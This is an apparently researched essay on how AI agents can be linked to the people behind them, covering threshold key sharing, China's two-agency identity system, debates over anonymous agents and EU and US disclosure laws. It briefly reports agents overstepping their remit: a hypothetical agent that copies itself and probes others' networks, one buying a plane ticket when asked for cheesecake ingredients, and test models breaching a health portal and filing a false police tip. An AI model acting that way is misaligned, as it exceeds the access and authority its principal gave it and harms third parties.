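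Suppose the key to Ruth's sealed name is 42. The issuer picks two random numbers, 5 and 3, and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*²

It gives each holder one point on the curve and then destroys the curve itself.

| Holder | *x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A court | 1 | 50 |
| The data protection authority | 2 | 64 |
| A consumer association | 3 | 84 |
| A bar association | 4 | 110 |
| A university | 5 | 142 |

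Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out where it starts, at *x* = 0. For the first three, the calculation is 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. For the last three, it is 10 × 84 − 15 × 110 + 6 × 142 = 42. With only two points, there is a curve that starts at any number you like, so two holders know no more than an outsider. (Real schemes work with remainders, as in the token example, because otherwise the size of a share could give something away.)

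If each holder independently had a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request, at least three would agree about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single key holder. The scheme also usually still works when some holders lose their shares or go out of business. If each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, a proper request fails only about 0.9% of the time.

Ruth could seal a false name, so either the issuer that checked her passport must seal her name or she must prove in zero knowledge that the sealed name matches her credential. Each person's record also needs separate protection, or the holders could read everyone's name after opening one record. The bookshop then receives a pseudonym and proof that a genuine sealed name exists. If it needs the name, it must persuade three of the five holders to open her record.

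The arithmetic also depends on the holders being independent. If one minister can give orders to all five, there is in effect one holder. He and colleagues raise this objection to threshold schemes. They expect the state would appoint the holders in a national system anyway, and that managing keys across so many institutions would be expensive. But they concede that a threshold scheme protects better against abuse than the system they helped to build.

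### China's two-agency system

That system divides knowledge between government departments. It does not divide a key. Suppose Ruth lived in China and wanted to link her agent to her identity. According to He and colleagues, this is what would happen:

1. She opens an app from the State Information Center, a public institution under China's main economic planning agency. The app sends her to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which verifies who she is, partly by scanning her face.
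2. The ministry tells the center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number for her. The number is always the same for Ruth at the center and different at any other organisation, so it works as a pairwise pseudonym. The center gives her a decentralised identifier without learning her name. She has to do all this only once.
3. She installs the center's connector, a piece of software that runs next to the agent on her own computer, phone or cloud account. The agent creates a key pair. The center registers the public key and issues a credential that links it to Ruth's identifier. She repeats this step for each new agent.
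4. When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it shows a fresh proof that a verified person is behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

If the agent defrauds the service, investigators take the stored proof to the center and order it to hand over the reference number. They then order the ministry to turn the number into a name. No one else sees both pieces of information.

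| Party | What it holds | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Ruth's reference number and identity | Which agents she has |
| State Information Center | Her reference number and the keys and addresses of all her agents | Her name |
| China Internet Network Information Center, which assigns the agents' addresses | Each agent's address, public key and current location online | Which person or reference number it belongs to |
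| A service that the agent calls | Proofs showing which agent called, and when | Her reference number and name |
| Investigators, after both orders | The agent, the reference number and her name | |

When the principal is a company, a government register of organisations replaces the ministry, since company details are largely public. If Ruth's agent creates sub-agents that use the same connector, they share its keys, so a trace can identify Ruth but not which of them acted. Linking an agent is voluntary under current law, but services may refuse agents without the credential.

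He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding and acknowledge its main weakness, writing that "the separation is structural and procedural, not cryptographic". Staff at both agencies are supposed to refuse improper requests, but if they don't, no technical barrier stops the system from processing those requests like proper ones. The system was designed this way because the ministry's service already had a mode that returns only a reference number, and a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding the national service. This is a reasonable engineering explanation, but it gives Ruth no additional protection.

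The paper is an insider's account. Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which co-developed the system and owns part of the company that runs it. The State Information Center owns the majority of that company. His co-authors work for the center, for the address registry, and for the organisation that manages the company register. They disclose these ties, and they also say that outsiders can't reproduce or independently verify the system. *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024) describes an earlier identity project that Red Date developed with a subsidiary of the police ministry and a design institute of China Mobile. CoinGeek's *China blockchain-based ID experiment aims to stop data leaks* reports that when critics objected to the government's access to personal data in that project, Yifan He replied that people everywhere need government-issued photo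 ID to board a plane. But people don't usually have to show ID in everyday places such as bookshops.

### Did it launch?

He and colleagues planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but neither the ministry nor the center appears to have announced one by early December. Several other Chinese systems for identifying agents came out in those months and could easily be mistaken for this one.

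At a conference in Beijing in July, officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents (Lin and Zhang, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, 2026). The codes are part of a set of national standards for connecting agents. On 18 September the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, began a trial of its own agent identity network in the city of Xiamen, following one in Beijing. The network registers agents, checks their identities and helps them find one another, and six applications joined at the start (厦门日报, *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行*, 2026). The academy has also opened the network to outside users (证券时报, *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*).

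The most likely candidate is a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities, which organisers at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen released on 4 November. 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过* (2026) doesn't name the platform's operator or mention any division of data between two agencies, so there is no good reason to treat the platform as the same system.

The half of the system that holds people's names is already running. The ministry launched its online identity service on 15 July 2025, after a pilot of about a year, and The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* reports that it is officially voluntary. More than six million people had activated an ID by May 2025, according to ministry figures in Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*. There are no comparable figures for agents, but He and colleagues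 have promised to report how many agents people link and how often investigators trace one, where the government allows it. They have also committed not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it could mean that few people use the system.

### Old objections to back doors

Security experts have long opposed "exceptional access", a built-in way for governments to read encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known statement of their case. Identity escrow differs importantly in that it reveals a name, not the contents of messages. But the medical site already has a record of the agent's question about the illness, so anyone who links the agent to Ruth also learns the sensitive question it asked for her.

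Thieves are the easiest threat to answer. He and colleagues argue that their design has no central database worth stealing, since half of the link is useless without the other half. This is largely right as far as the ministry's half goes, although a stolen list of identities would be harmful in its own right. (In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what was said to be data on a billion people from the Shanghai police, and journalists confirmed that some of the entries were genuine.)

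The center's half reveals more than the argument assumes. Because Ruth's reference number is the same for all her agents, the center can see that they belong to one person. Suppose she uses separate agents for the bookshop and the medical site so that the two sites can't link her activity. The bookshop knows the name of the customer behind the first agent because it delivers her parcels. A thief with the shop's records and the center's list could trace her name to the first agent, and from there to the second, without stealing anything from the ministry. He and colleagues mention that a separate reference number for each agent would stop the center from building such profiles but make it harder to revoke all of one person's credentials at once.

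Access systems meant for the authorities also attract intruders. In 2004 and 2005, someone switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Splitting the data makes such intrusions harder, and a real threshold scheme makes them harder still.

Compelled disclosure is a more serious problem for the Chinese design. One of the two agencies that must be ordered to disclose is the ministry that runs the police, which weakens the safeguard that two orders should in principle leave two records. Investigators who can get a name from their own ministry need the cooperation of only one outside body, so the design may give only half the protection it seems to against the police, the most likely requester. No one has to notify Ruth, so she wouldn't find out.

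Oversight is weak for a similar reason. Each agency may log its part in a trace, but He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently combine the logs to check a complete trace, since whoever did so would learn both halves. An auditor could still make some checks without seeing any names. If both agencies recorded the number of the court order behind each request, the auditor could check that every number appears in both logs and matches a real order. Both agencies could also publish how many requests they received. These measures would make improper traces easier to detect, though they would not prevent them.

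Uses also tend to widen. A power created for serious fraud can spread to minor offences, civil disputes and routine monitoring, and the system's engineers can do little to prevent that. There are already signs of expansion in China, though not yet in the tracing power itself. Caixin Global's *New rules issued for online identity verification* (2025) describes the online identity service as voluntary. A Tsinghua University professor quoted in 羊城晚报's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026) expects people eventually to use it wherever they now show an identity document, including for train travel, hotels and cash withdrawals. The current five-year plan calls for wider use of the service and for identity standards for agents, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. China's market regulator intends eventually to make the standards behind the separate agent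 identity codes mandatory (etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026)). None of this obliges anyone to link an agent to their name through the two-agency system, but a voluntary credential would be much harder to refuse if services came to expect it.

### When are the courts good enough?

Every form of escrow depends on someone who can refuse an improper request. He and colleagues address this with a framework based on the legal idea of proportionality, which requires a measure to have a proper purpose, actually serve it, intrude no more than necessary, and do enough good to justify its harms. They use it to choose among three arrangements. In a user-controlled system such as the European wallet, Ruth decides what to disclose. In state escrow, the government can unmask her but businesses can't. In a threshold scheme, several holders have to agree to unmask her.

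Their choice depends mainly on whether the principal has more reason to fear companies or the state. The framework favours state escrow if companies are the greater threat, because escrow keeps her name from them, and user control if the state is. Two other considerations can change the answer. Escrow is easier to justify where an agent's actions have serious legal consequences, but they write "do not deploy escrow here" of places where courts don't credibly restrain the authorities.

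They then decline to say whether China passes, leaving the quality of judicial oversight to legal experts. Their restraint is understandable because they work for the institutions concerned, but it leaves the most important question unanswered. Chinese police can generally approve searches without going to a judge, so the framework, taken at face value, gives a strong reason not to use escrow for anything the state might want to punish.

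A more general problem is that the framework allows for only one main threat per person. Ruth may fear the marketing department on one errand and the government on the next, and her bank already knows her name. She could use an escrowed pseudonym at the shop and an anonymous token at the medical site, as long as her agent doesn't show both the same address.

Victims also have reason to be dissatisfied with escrow, because they can't unmask anyone themselves and must rely on an official to decide that the case is worth opening. He and his colleagues defend this by arguing that nosy companies could also use any power given to victims. They are probably right, but someone who has lost $2 will rarely get a court order. A registry could help by counting complaints against a pseudonym and asking for an order once there are enough.

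Cases that cross borders are harder still. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong courts will refuse requests from countries without them to reveal who is behind an agent, and that the agent economy will split between the two groups. If so, a shop that accepts a foreign agent's credential may have no way to find out the sealed name behind it. Fraudsters would also have a reason to register where requests from abroad are least likely to succeed.

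## Should agents be identifiable by default?

Pseudonyms, tokens and escrow let Ruth's agent show a service almost as much or as little about her as anyone wants. The default determines what the agent shows when nobody has made a specific case for showing more. The five main positions on what that default should be differ much more over her illness query than over her bank transfer.

| Position | Looking up the illness | Buying the $14 paperback | Moving $9,000 |
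|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymous agents | The agent carries a traceable link to Ruth | The same | The bank checks the link and her authority |
| Anonymity unless the stakes are high | No identification | Probably none | The bank can demand her identity first |
| Tiered checks | The site can ignore the agent's identifier | The shop can check that the identifier exists | The bank asks who the principal is and what she authorised |
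| IDs for institutions only | None, because the agent is personal | None | No agent ID, but the bank must still know its customer |
| Anonymity as a civil right | None | None, and the agent hides her address too | Hard to reconcile with banking law |

### No anonymous agents

Identity companies commonly hold that every agent should be traceable to a verified person or firm. He et al. describe "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement in the industry, citing Okta, Ping Identity, Descope and authID. Entrust's *What is Know Your Agent (KYA)?* urges organisations to establish whom agents represent. Artem Popov, who heads fraud prevention at the verification company Sumsub, says in Biometric Update's *Sumsub, Teleport each release tools for managing AI agents at scale* that "automation itself isn't the problem – anonymity is". These companies sell identity products, so they would profit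 if this view were widely adopted.

Sumsub's product is less absolute than its slogan. According to Sumsub's *From AI Agents to Know Your Agent* (2026), the software looks for signs of automation, estimates the risk, and requires a live face scan only when the risk passes a threshold, so many harmless agents would never trigger one. The scan links the agent to a verified user and that user's face. If a business later bans the user, it can also block the face, so the user can't get around the ban by opening a new account.

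Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who are not selling a product, argue for traceability in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a homeowner in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up the internet connection. The app's agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents, some of which probe nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that did the probing no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the route.

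Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law needs "thin identity", a link from every AI action to a human principal. They also want "thick identity", which would distinguish AI agents with different goals so that the law could penalise the agents themselves. To provide both, they propose a new kind of corporation that humans own and AIs run. Each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owners.

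The story is a strong argument for identifying agents in advance. Investigators can often find a human witness months later, but they can't question a deleted agent, so any link to a principal has to exist before something goes wrong. That link may still achieve little, since here it leads to the homeowner, whom the FBI had already found and who knew less about the crime than anyone. Arbel and colleagues accept that the law might not hold such a person liable, which is partly why they don't think thin identity is enough.

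Requiring every agent to be identifiable would also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues, who developed the idea of identity binding, warn that even the threat of losing anonymity could deter whistleblowers, discourage new ideas and expose people to doxxing, the publication of private details to invite harassment. They conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents. If a nurse had her agent send a newspaper evidence of fraud at her hospital, defenders of universal binding could reply that escrow would hide her name from everyone, including the newspaper, until a court intervened. That should reassure someone buying a book, but it would reassure the nurse much less if the government ran both the hospital and the escrow.

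*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says an organisation should admit only registered customer agents, because accepting any other means "accepting a counterparty about whom it knows nothing". Registration would also give customers a verifiable record of what their agents did, which Ruth might want if she and her bank disagreed about the transfer. But some businesses already accept customers they know nothing about, such as bookshops that sell books for cash.

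### Anonymity until the stakes rise

Shavit and colleagues start from the opposite default, under which agents may often stay anonymous but third parties can demand identification when the stakes are high. This avoids building a register of everyone's ordinary activity. They also warn that even monitoring meant to protect users can lead them to censor themselves, and that authoritarian governments could use it for central control.

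People often don't recognise high stakes beforehand. Nobody would have demanded identification for posts on a German software wiki with almost no readers. If a thousand people each lose $2 to the same agent, each of them saw only a trivial purchase. By the time anyone asks who was responsible, the agent may be gone. Operators could keep session records for a few months to answer late requests, but thieves and governments could then get at those records too.

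Requiring a name may also fail to prevent the harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Airlines already collect passengers' names, but that would not have stopped the sale. One remedy Shavit and colleagues mention is for the airline to require a human's consent to the purchase.

The white paper doesn't settle who decides whether the stakes are high. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard that could fill the gap. Platforms could restrict agents only in response to concrete risks, which they could show through past incidents or safety tests. A restriction would have to serve its aim, be the mildest measure that would work, and do more good than harm. A bank could easily justify asking who ordered a $9,000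 transfer, but a medical site that wanted its readers' names would have to explain why limiting the number of requests wouldn't work. This test is sensible, but it would need a law or a widely accepted norm behind it, because American platforms have almost unlimited discretion to block agents.

### Asking only for what the risk warrants

Hadfield and colleagues would use the registry described in the previous section to make checks stricter as the risk rises. They compare this to needing ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent trying to rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials would have to provide more identification than an agent buying a book.

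Unlike in Shavit and colleagues' approach, the link between the agent and Ruth exists before anyone asks for it. Investigators can therefore trace an agent that no longer exists, but somebody has to keep a registry. Checks at the counter can be as light as those for a cash sale, but the registry still records whose agent it is, so light checks do little for someone who mainly fears the registry.

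Hadfield and colleagues would let counterparties decide how much data they need. That works if a counterparty only wants to avoid fraud, but the bookshop can also make money from the data, so it has a reason to call every sale risky. Hadfield and colleagues would partly prevent this by letting agents control access to their profiles and by setting clear rules on how others may use the data. Ruth's agent can refuse a request, but this helps her only if the shop still serves it. A stronger safeguard would limit how much data a shop may request, as well as setting minimum checks. For a paperback already paid for, the limit could be the delivery address.

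Hadfield and colleagues also point out that identity systems can inconvenience people who don't use agents, because those people may have to prove they aren't AIs. Even a system with light checks for agents could burden someone who shops without one.

### IDs for institutions only

Another proposal would require IDs for agents that work for businesses and governments but not for personal agents, much as health inspectors visit restaurants but not private kitchens. Ruth's agent may have information about her illness, her travel plans and whom she is dating. If a certifying body had to examine the agent's instructions and memory before issuing an ID, it would learn all this too. A country with independent courts might keep such a body under control, but many countries couldn't or wouldn't. Under this proposal, the authorities would need a court order to obtain a personal agent's records.

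This addresses a real imbalance of power, but the man who sent 400 agents to collect vouchers is a private individual, and so are many scammers. The bookshop would have to assume that any agent without an ID was personal, with no way to check, so businesses would have a reason to send unlabelled agents. Some people also use one agent for both work and personal tasks, such as a freelance translator whose agent handles her invoices and her medical appointments. He and colleagues note that small businesses, too, have good reasons not to reveal their legal identity to every platform.

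The proposal would work better if the duty depended on what an agent does instead of who owns it. Contacting thousands of strangers or selling to the public could require an ID. But someone would still have to notice that one man was running 400 agents, which would require counting agents per person. An anonymous personhood credential could make this possible while letting individuals keep their names private, but they probably couldn't avoid every form of identification.

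### Anonymity as a civil right

In *Private Again*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang argue that anonymous agents could prevent discrimination that laws have struggled to stop. Much of this discrimination now happens through proxies, which are apparently neutral facts that stand in for a protected trait such as race. The office supplier Staples, for example, varied its online prices by customers' estimated location, including how close they were to a competitor's shop. A pricing model that isn't given a customer's race can still infer much of that information from postcodes and spending patterns. An agent that shops anonymously, using the virtual cards and parcel lockers mentioned earlier, hides the proxies as well, so the seller can't tell customers apart and treat them differently.

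The second half of the argument is less comforting. American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim, and Mukherjee and Chang explain why both would run into trouble:

- For disparate treatment, a customer has to show that the seller treated her worse than a similar customer outside her group. If both sent anonymous agents, the seller didn't know who either of them was and has no records with which to compare them.
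- For disparate impact, she has to show that an apparently neutral practice hurt her group more than others. Without the customers' demographics, a statistician has nothing to measure.

She might not get to trial. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a complaint has had to contain enough facts to make the accusation plausible. She would need the company's records to find those facts, but plaintiffs usually get access to records only after their complaint meets that standard. Programmes that favour disadvantaged groups would also suffer, since a contract reserved for minority-owned firms can't work if nobody knows who is bidding.

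Losing the proof would matter less if anonymity were complete, because there would be little discrimination to prove. The danger comes from partial anonymity. Suppose 1,000 of a shop's customers use an expensive operator, and 10% of them belong to a racial minority. Another 1,000 use a cheap operator, and 40% of them belong to that minority. The shop can see only the operator's signature, but it finds that users of the cheap operator compare prices less often, so it charges them $2 more. The surcharge applies to 400 of the 500 minority customers (80%) and 600 of the 1,500 others (40%). Minority customers therefore pay an average of $1.60 extra and everyone else $0.80, yet the shop's records contain no information about race. Mukherjee and Chang concede that fingerprints, payment data or a delivery address could reintroduce proxies like this one.

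They go too far, though, in concluding that the evidence can't exist. An investigator could send identical orders through both operators and discover the $2 difference without knowing any customer's name. A survey of the two operators' users could then show which groups pay it. That might be enough to start a disparate-impact case, but proving that a seller deliberately mistreated a particular person would be harder.

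Anonymity also wouldn't protect people in some of the places where discrimination does the most damage. Mukherjee and Chang cite research that found algorithmic lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than similar white borrowers. Shopping anonymously can protect people from discrimination by shops, but a lender needs to know who will repay the loan, and landlords and employers also need to know whom they are dealing with.

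Even there, it could leave some people worse off. The first users of good privacy agents will probably be wealthy and technically skilled, so sellers would concentrate their profiling on everyone else. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the state could provide or subsidise such agents, as public libraries provide internet access. They also suspect that retailers would ban agents to get their customer profiles back. They compare requiring all buyers to be identifiable with the laws that forced free Black Americans to carry papers before the Civil War. The comparison is strained, because people caught without papers risked jail or enslavement, whereas Ruth can still buy the book herself, though the shop would then get her data.

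To deal with abuse, Mukherjee and Chang suggest that agent providers could keep records that only a judge could release, and that insurance could compensate fraud victims. Ruth would then be anonymous to the shop but not to a court, much as she would be under Hadfield and colleagues' escrow. The two positions would still differ on whether the shop could ask for more information.

### The parity argument

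*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) makes the parity argument that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents: "An anonymous human can browse freely — their agent should too." The agent could read a newspaper that person subscribes to, but couldn't copy a million articles for resale, because the person couldn't either. With each request, it would send a few lines stating which system it is, that its user is anonymous, what the purpose is and how heavily it expects to use the site. Websites would normally limit its rate of requests instead of blocking it.

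Pattison and colleagues compare an agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. Anyone who blocks the relative also blocks the patient. They acknowledge that a newspaper may forbid Ruth to share her login with a friend, but they distinguish the agent because, unlike the friend, it would never have bought its own subscription. This argument overlooks the agent's operator, which could keep the articles to train its next model. Pattison and colleagues would treat that as a breach of the agent's duty to Ruth, but the newspaper can't see it happening. The newspaper therefore has a good reason to ask who operates the agent, but not for Ruth's name.

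They also want agents to identify themselves and their principals to platforms, which seems to contradict parity wherever people can browse anonymously. Their compromise is for agents in such places to show by default that somebody authorised them, without showing who. This gives both sides most of what they want, provided the platform trusts whoever vouches for the authorisation.

Parity is a persuasive reason not to take away anonymity people already have, but it supports less than its defenders sometimes suggest. It gives agents no anonymity at the bank, where Ruth has to identify herself anyway. It doesn't rule out operator signatures either, because her browser's fingerprint typically reveals more about her than a signature shared by five million people. And it can't justify the extra anonymity Mukherjee and Chang want, because ordinary online shoppers don't have it. Their case would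 be stronger if they compared their agents with people who pay cash in a shop.

According to Bandara and colleagues, websites have always assumed that an anonymous visitor is a single person who browses at human speed for personal use and remains answerable for what they do. A few hundred agents can violate the first two assumptions in an afternoon.

### The scale argument

Anonymity has been tolerable partly because people get tired. Someone who spends eight hours a day writing fake restaurant reviews, at ten minutes each, produces 48 a day. If the same person ran a thousand agents around the clock at that pace, they would produce 144,000. A rule that worked when each anonymous person could do only a little harm may fail when one person can do far more.

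The traffic figures that people cite for this argument are weaker than they look. Hadfield and colleagues report Cloudflare's finding that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700%. But by one count bots already made up 52% of web traffic in 2016, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*. Bandara and colleagues cite a mid-2025 measure in which Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with about 14 for Google's. But a crawler that collects pages in bulk is very different from an agent that looks something up for Ruth. Pattison and colleagues say that training-data scrapers, which their principles wouldn't protect, still cause most of the extra load.

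Personal agents do generate more traffic than their users would. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If the medical site allowed 50 anonymous requests a day, which is generous for a human reader, Ruth's agent might use them up on its third question. Sites may need to set higher limits for agents or charge for heavy use, but they can do either without asking for a name.

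The scale argument therefore mostly supports limiting how much each person can do anonymously. Requiring names is a clumsy way to do this, because names limit activity only if a service counts what each person does, and it can count just as well using pseudonyms or anonymous tokens. Identification is easier to justify where a single action can do serious damage, such as ordering dangerous biological material, but the reason is then the danger, which is the same when a person places the order by hand.

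Scale also helps people who want to monitor others. Identifying an anonymous writer used to take a skilled investigator several days, so few people were worth the effort. In experiments by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent did it for $1 to $4. Cheap agents may be a reason to reconsider anonymity, but they are also a reason to reconsider permanent identifiers, since they can search whatever records those identifiers create.

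Together, the two arguments suggest that each person should keep about one person's worth of anonymity, however many agents they run. Ruth shouldn't lose hers by using an agent (parity), and the man with 400 agents shouldn't get 400 people's worth (scale).

### Can a label on bots unmask people?

An agent discloses much less by saying that it is an AI than by naming its principal. Suppose Ruth's agent joins an online support group for people with her illness. The members may reasonably want to know whether they are confiding in a person, and Pattison and colleagues accept that some spaces may exclude agents for this reason. An AI label would tell the members this without requiring everyone to give a name, which would drive many of them away.

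Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that enforcing even a duty to label bots can threaten anonymity. They imagine an account that often posts eccentric criticism of local politicians. One of these politicians, who is up for re-election, suspects that the account is an unlabelled bot and complains to a prosecutor. To investigate, the prosecutor has to find out who is behind the account. If a person is writing the posts, she has broken no law, but she may have to reveal her identity to prove it.

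American courts normally protect anonymous speakers better than this. Someone who wants to unmask a critic in order to sue for defamation typically has to notify the critic, specify the offending statements and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm of unmasking. A badly drafted bot law could give the politician an easier route, because he would only have to say that the account seemed automated.

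The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay reaches a similar conclusion about the platforms. A label doesn't reveal anyone's name, but a person who wants to contest a label would probably have to prove their identity. An early version of California's bot law included a provision, later dropped, that would have given platforms 72 hours to decide whether each reported account was a bot. This would have let people silence opponents by reporting them, since a platform that is unsure has every reason to remove the account. Broad definitions of a bot can also cover people who use voice-to-text software because of a disability.

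When Lamo and Calo were writing, people could usually prove they were human by holding a conversation. Language models have removed that option. Lamo and Calo suggested that a platform or a trusted third party could certify that an account was human without naming its owner, but they noted that a prosecutor wouldn't have to accept the certification. A law could require prosecutors to accept it, but someone could still use another person's personhood credential to run a bot.

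Placing the duty on operators would be safer. The company that runs Ruth's agent knows it is software and can label its posts, so no human has to prove anything. People who run their own agents could still leave the label off, and catching them would bring back the original problem. A legislature might reasonably accept that gap for political speech and pursue unlabelled agents only for fraud or another offence that would justify unmasking a person.

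Labels can also make automated posts easy to find, which lets platforms or foreign governments block all of them, including parody and criticism. Lamo and Calo don't oppose labelling altogether. They recommend using existing laws first, limiting new ones to particular kinds of bots and particular harms, and giving people a way to show that they comply without giving up their anonymity. They suggest starting with commercial bots, because American law allows more regulation of commercial speech. Their argument covers software that communicates with the public, not programs that merely buy things or collect data. It is a good reason to be careful about what agents must disclose when they post on a forum, but it has little bearing on a $9,000 transfer.

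## What do governments require of AI agents?

As of December 2026, most rules that apply to agents require software only to disclose that it is software when it talks to a person. No country seems to require every agent to carry an identifier or to name its principal. Estonia and China are building systems that could later support such a requirement, though both are voluntary so far. European law, by contrast, limits when a shop may insist on a customer's name.

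### The EU's duty to disclose an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act but not this one (Cobalt, 2026). According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the only requirement delayed within Article 50 was that older systems mark AI-generated content. That delay ended on 2 December.

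The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. For Ruth's agent this is normally the operator, even if it is outside the EU, as long as people use the system's output in the EU. The duty covers open-source systems, but not separate components such as a downloaded model. If Ruth built her own agent from such components, it is unclear who would have the duty. The Act exempts private individuals from its rules for users of AI, but its definition of a provider includes individuals, so on a literal reading she might be one.

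The Act never uses the word "agent". Conventus Law reports that the European Commission considered adding the concept through the Omnibus and decided against it. Instead, the Commission addressed agents in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build agents on their own general-purpose models, so those companies have good reason to follow the guidelines.

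The Commission considers an agent covered if it can interact with people while it makes bookings, handles correspondence, negotiates or buys things. Providers often can't know in advance whether their agent will interact with a person. When they can't, they should design it to disclose that it is an AI wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. Agents must also disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting".

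The second half of that sentence is surprising, because Article 50(1) mentions only that the system is an AI. A company could plausibly argue in court that the Commission has added a duty that legislators never enacted. The Commission also doesn't specify whether the agent has to give a legal name. It says the duty is needed to show who delegated authority and who is accountable, and a pseudonym that a court could trace to Ruth might be enough for that. On the strictest reading, though, an agent that asked a question in a support group for people with Ruth's illness would have to tell the members who she is, which the Commission probably didn't intend.

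The disclosure has to be something a person can notice, such as a label at the top of an email. The Commission considers machine-readable marks insufficient on their own, so an operator that signs its agents' web requests must still tell people when they are talking to an AI. An agent must also answer honestly if someone asks whether it is an AI. The Commission suggests that credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets could help agents prove who they are.

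There are two exceptions. The first applies when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, and the Commission reads it narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), a coding assistant for professional developers may qualify, for example, but a chatbot on a consumer helpdesk does not. The second lets systems authorised by law to investigate crime, including undercover AI agents, conceal that they are AI. It doesn't cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes.

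Anyone can complain to the national authorities that enforce Article 50. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### What if only a website is on the other side?

Article 50(1) protects natural persons, not web servers. The European Commission excludes calls between AI systems from this rule if no person is meant to receive the output. The same logic should apply to ordinary websites. When Ruth's agent fetches an article about her illness or fills in an order form that no employee reads, the operator probably owes no disclosure to anyone except Ruth.

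That changes if an employee of the bookshop writes to ask whether Ruth would accept a used copy. The agent's reply goes to a person, so it should carry a label. The operator can't avoid this by routing the messages through a second agent, because the Commission's position covers such chains. If the shop's own chatbot negotiates with Ruth's agent, neither has to tell the other that it is an AI. But Ruth's agent should remind her that it is an AI at key steps, such as when she approves the order. This also applies when it has relied on another AI's output.

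Neither of the two 2026 incidents described earlier fits the rule well. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal involved only a server, so a European version would have broken other laws but probably not Article 50(1). The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. Officers read such tips, but the Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange, and nobody can reply to a tip without contact details. Both models were also running in internal tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release but not testing in real-world conditions, and a test on live websites could count as either.

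An AI label is therefore a poor tool for managing automated traffic to a website, and legislators didn't design it for that purpose. South Korea's AI law is similarly limited. Since January 2026, it has required companies to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI. Under that rule, a company has to tell Ruth, who uses the product, but not the bookshop.

### American bot laws

California passed the best-known bot law in 2018. Since July 2019, the law has banned using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the fact that it is a bot. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law sets no penalty of its own, but the state's attorney general can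 seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law.

Later state laws mostly protect consumers from businesses' chatbots:

| Law | In force | Who must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots | July 2019 | Anyone using a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | From the start, to avoid liability |
| Utah, generative AI | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | If the consumer clearly asks; licensed professionals must disclose at the outset of high-risk conversations |
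| Maine, chatbots in trade | September 2025 | Businesses dealing with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could think the chatbot is human |
| New York, AI companions | November 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | At the start and at least every three hours in long conversations |
| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person could think the chatbot is human |

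These laws were written for businesses that use AI to deal with consumers, whereas Ruth's agent works for a customer dealing with a business. A bookshop isn't a consumer, so the laws of Utah and Maine don't entitle it to know that an AI placed the order.

California's 2018 law is less clear. It defines a "person" to include companies, so in principle a bookshop can be the victim of a deceptive bot even if no employee reads the order. Ruth wouldn't be breaking the law, because her agent doesn't deceive the shop to get the book. The man who sends 400 agents to collect $5 vouchers might be, because his agents pose as separate new customers, and he could be said to mislead the shop about them to get a sale on better terms. But the law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are almost all automated, which may exclude an account that a person also uses by hand.

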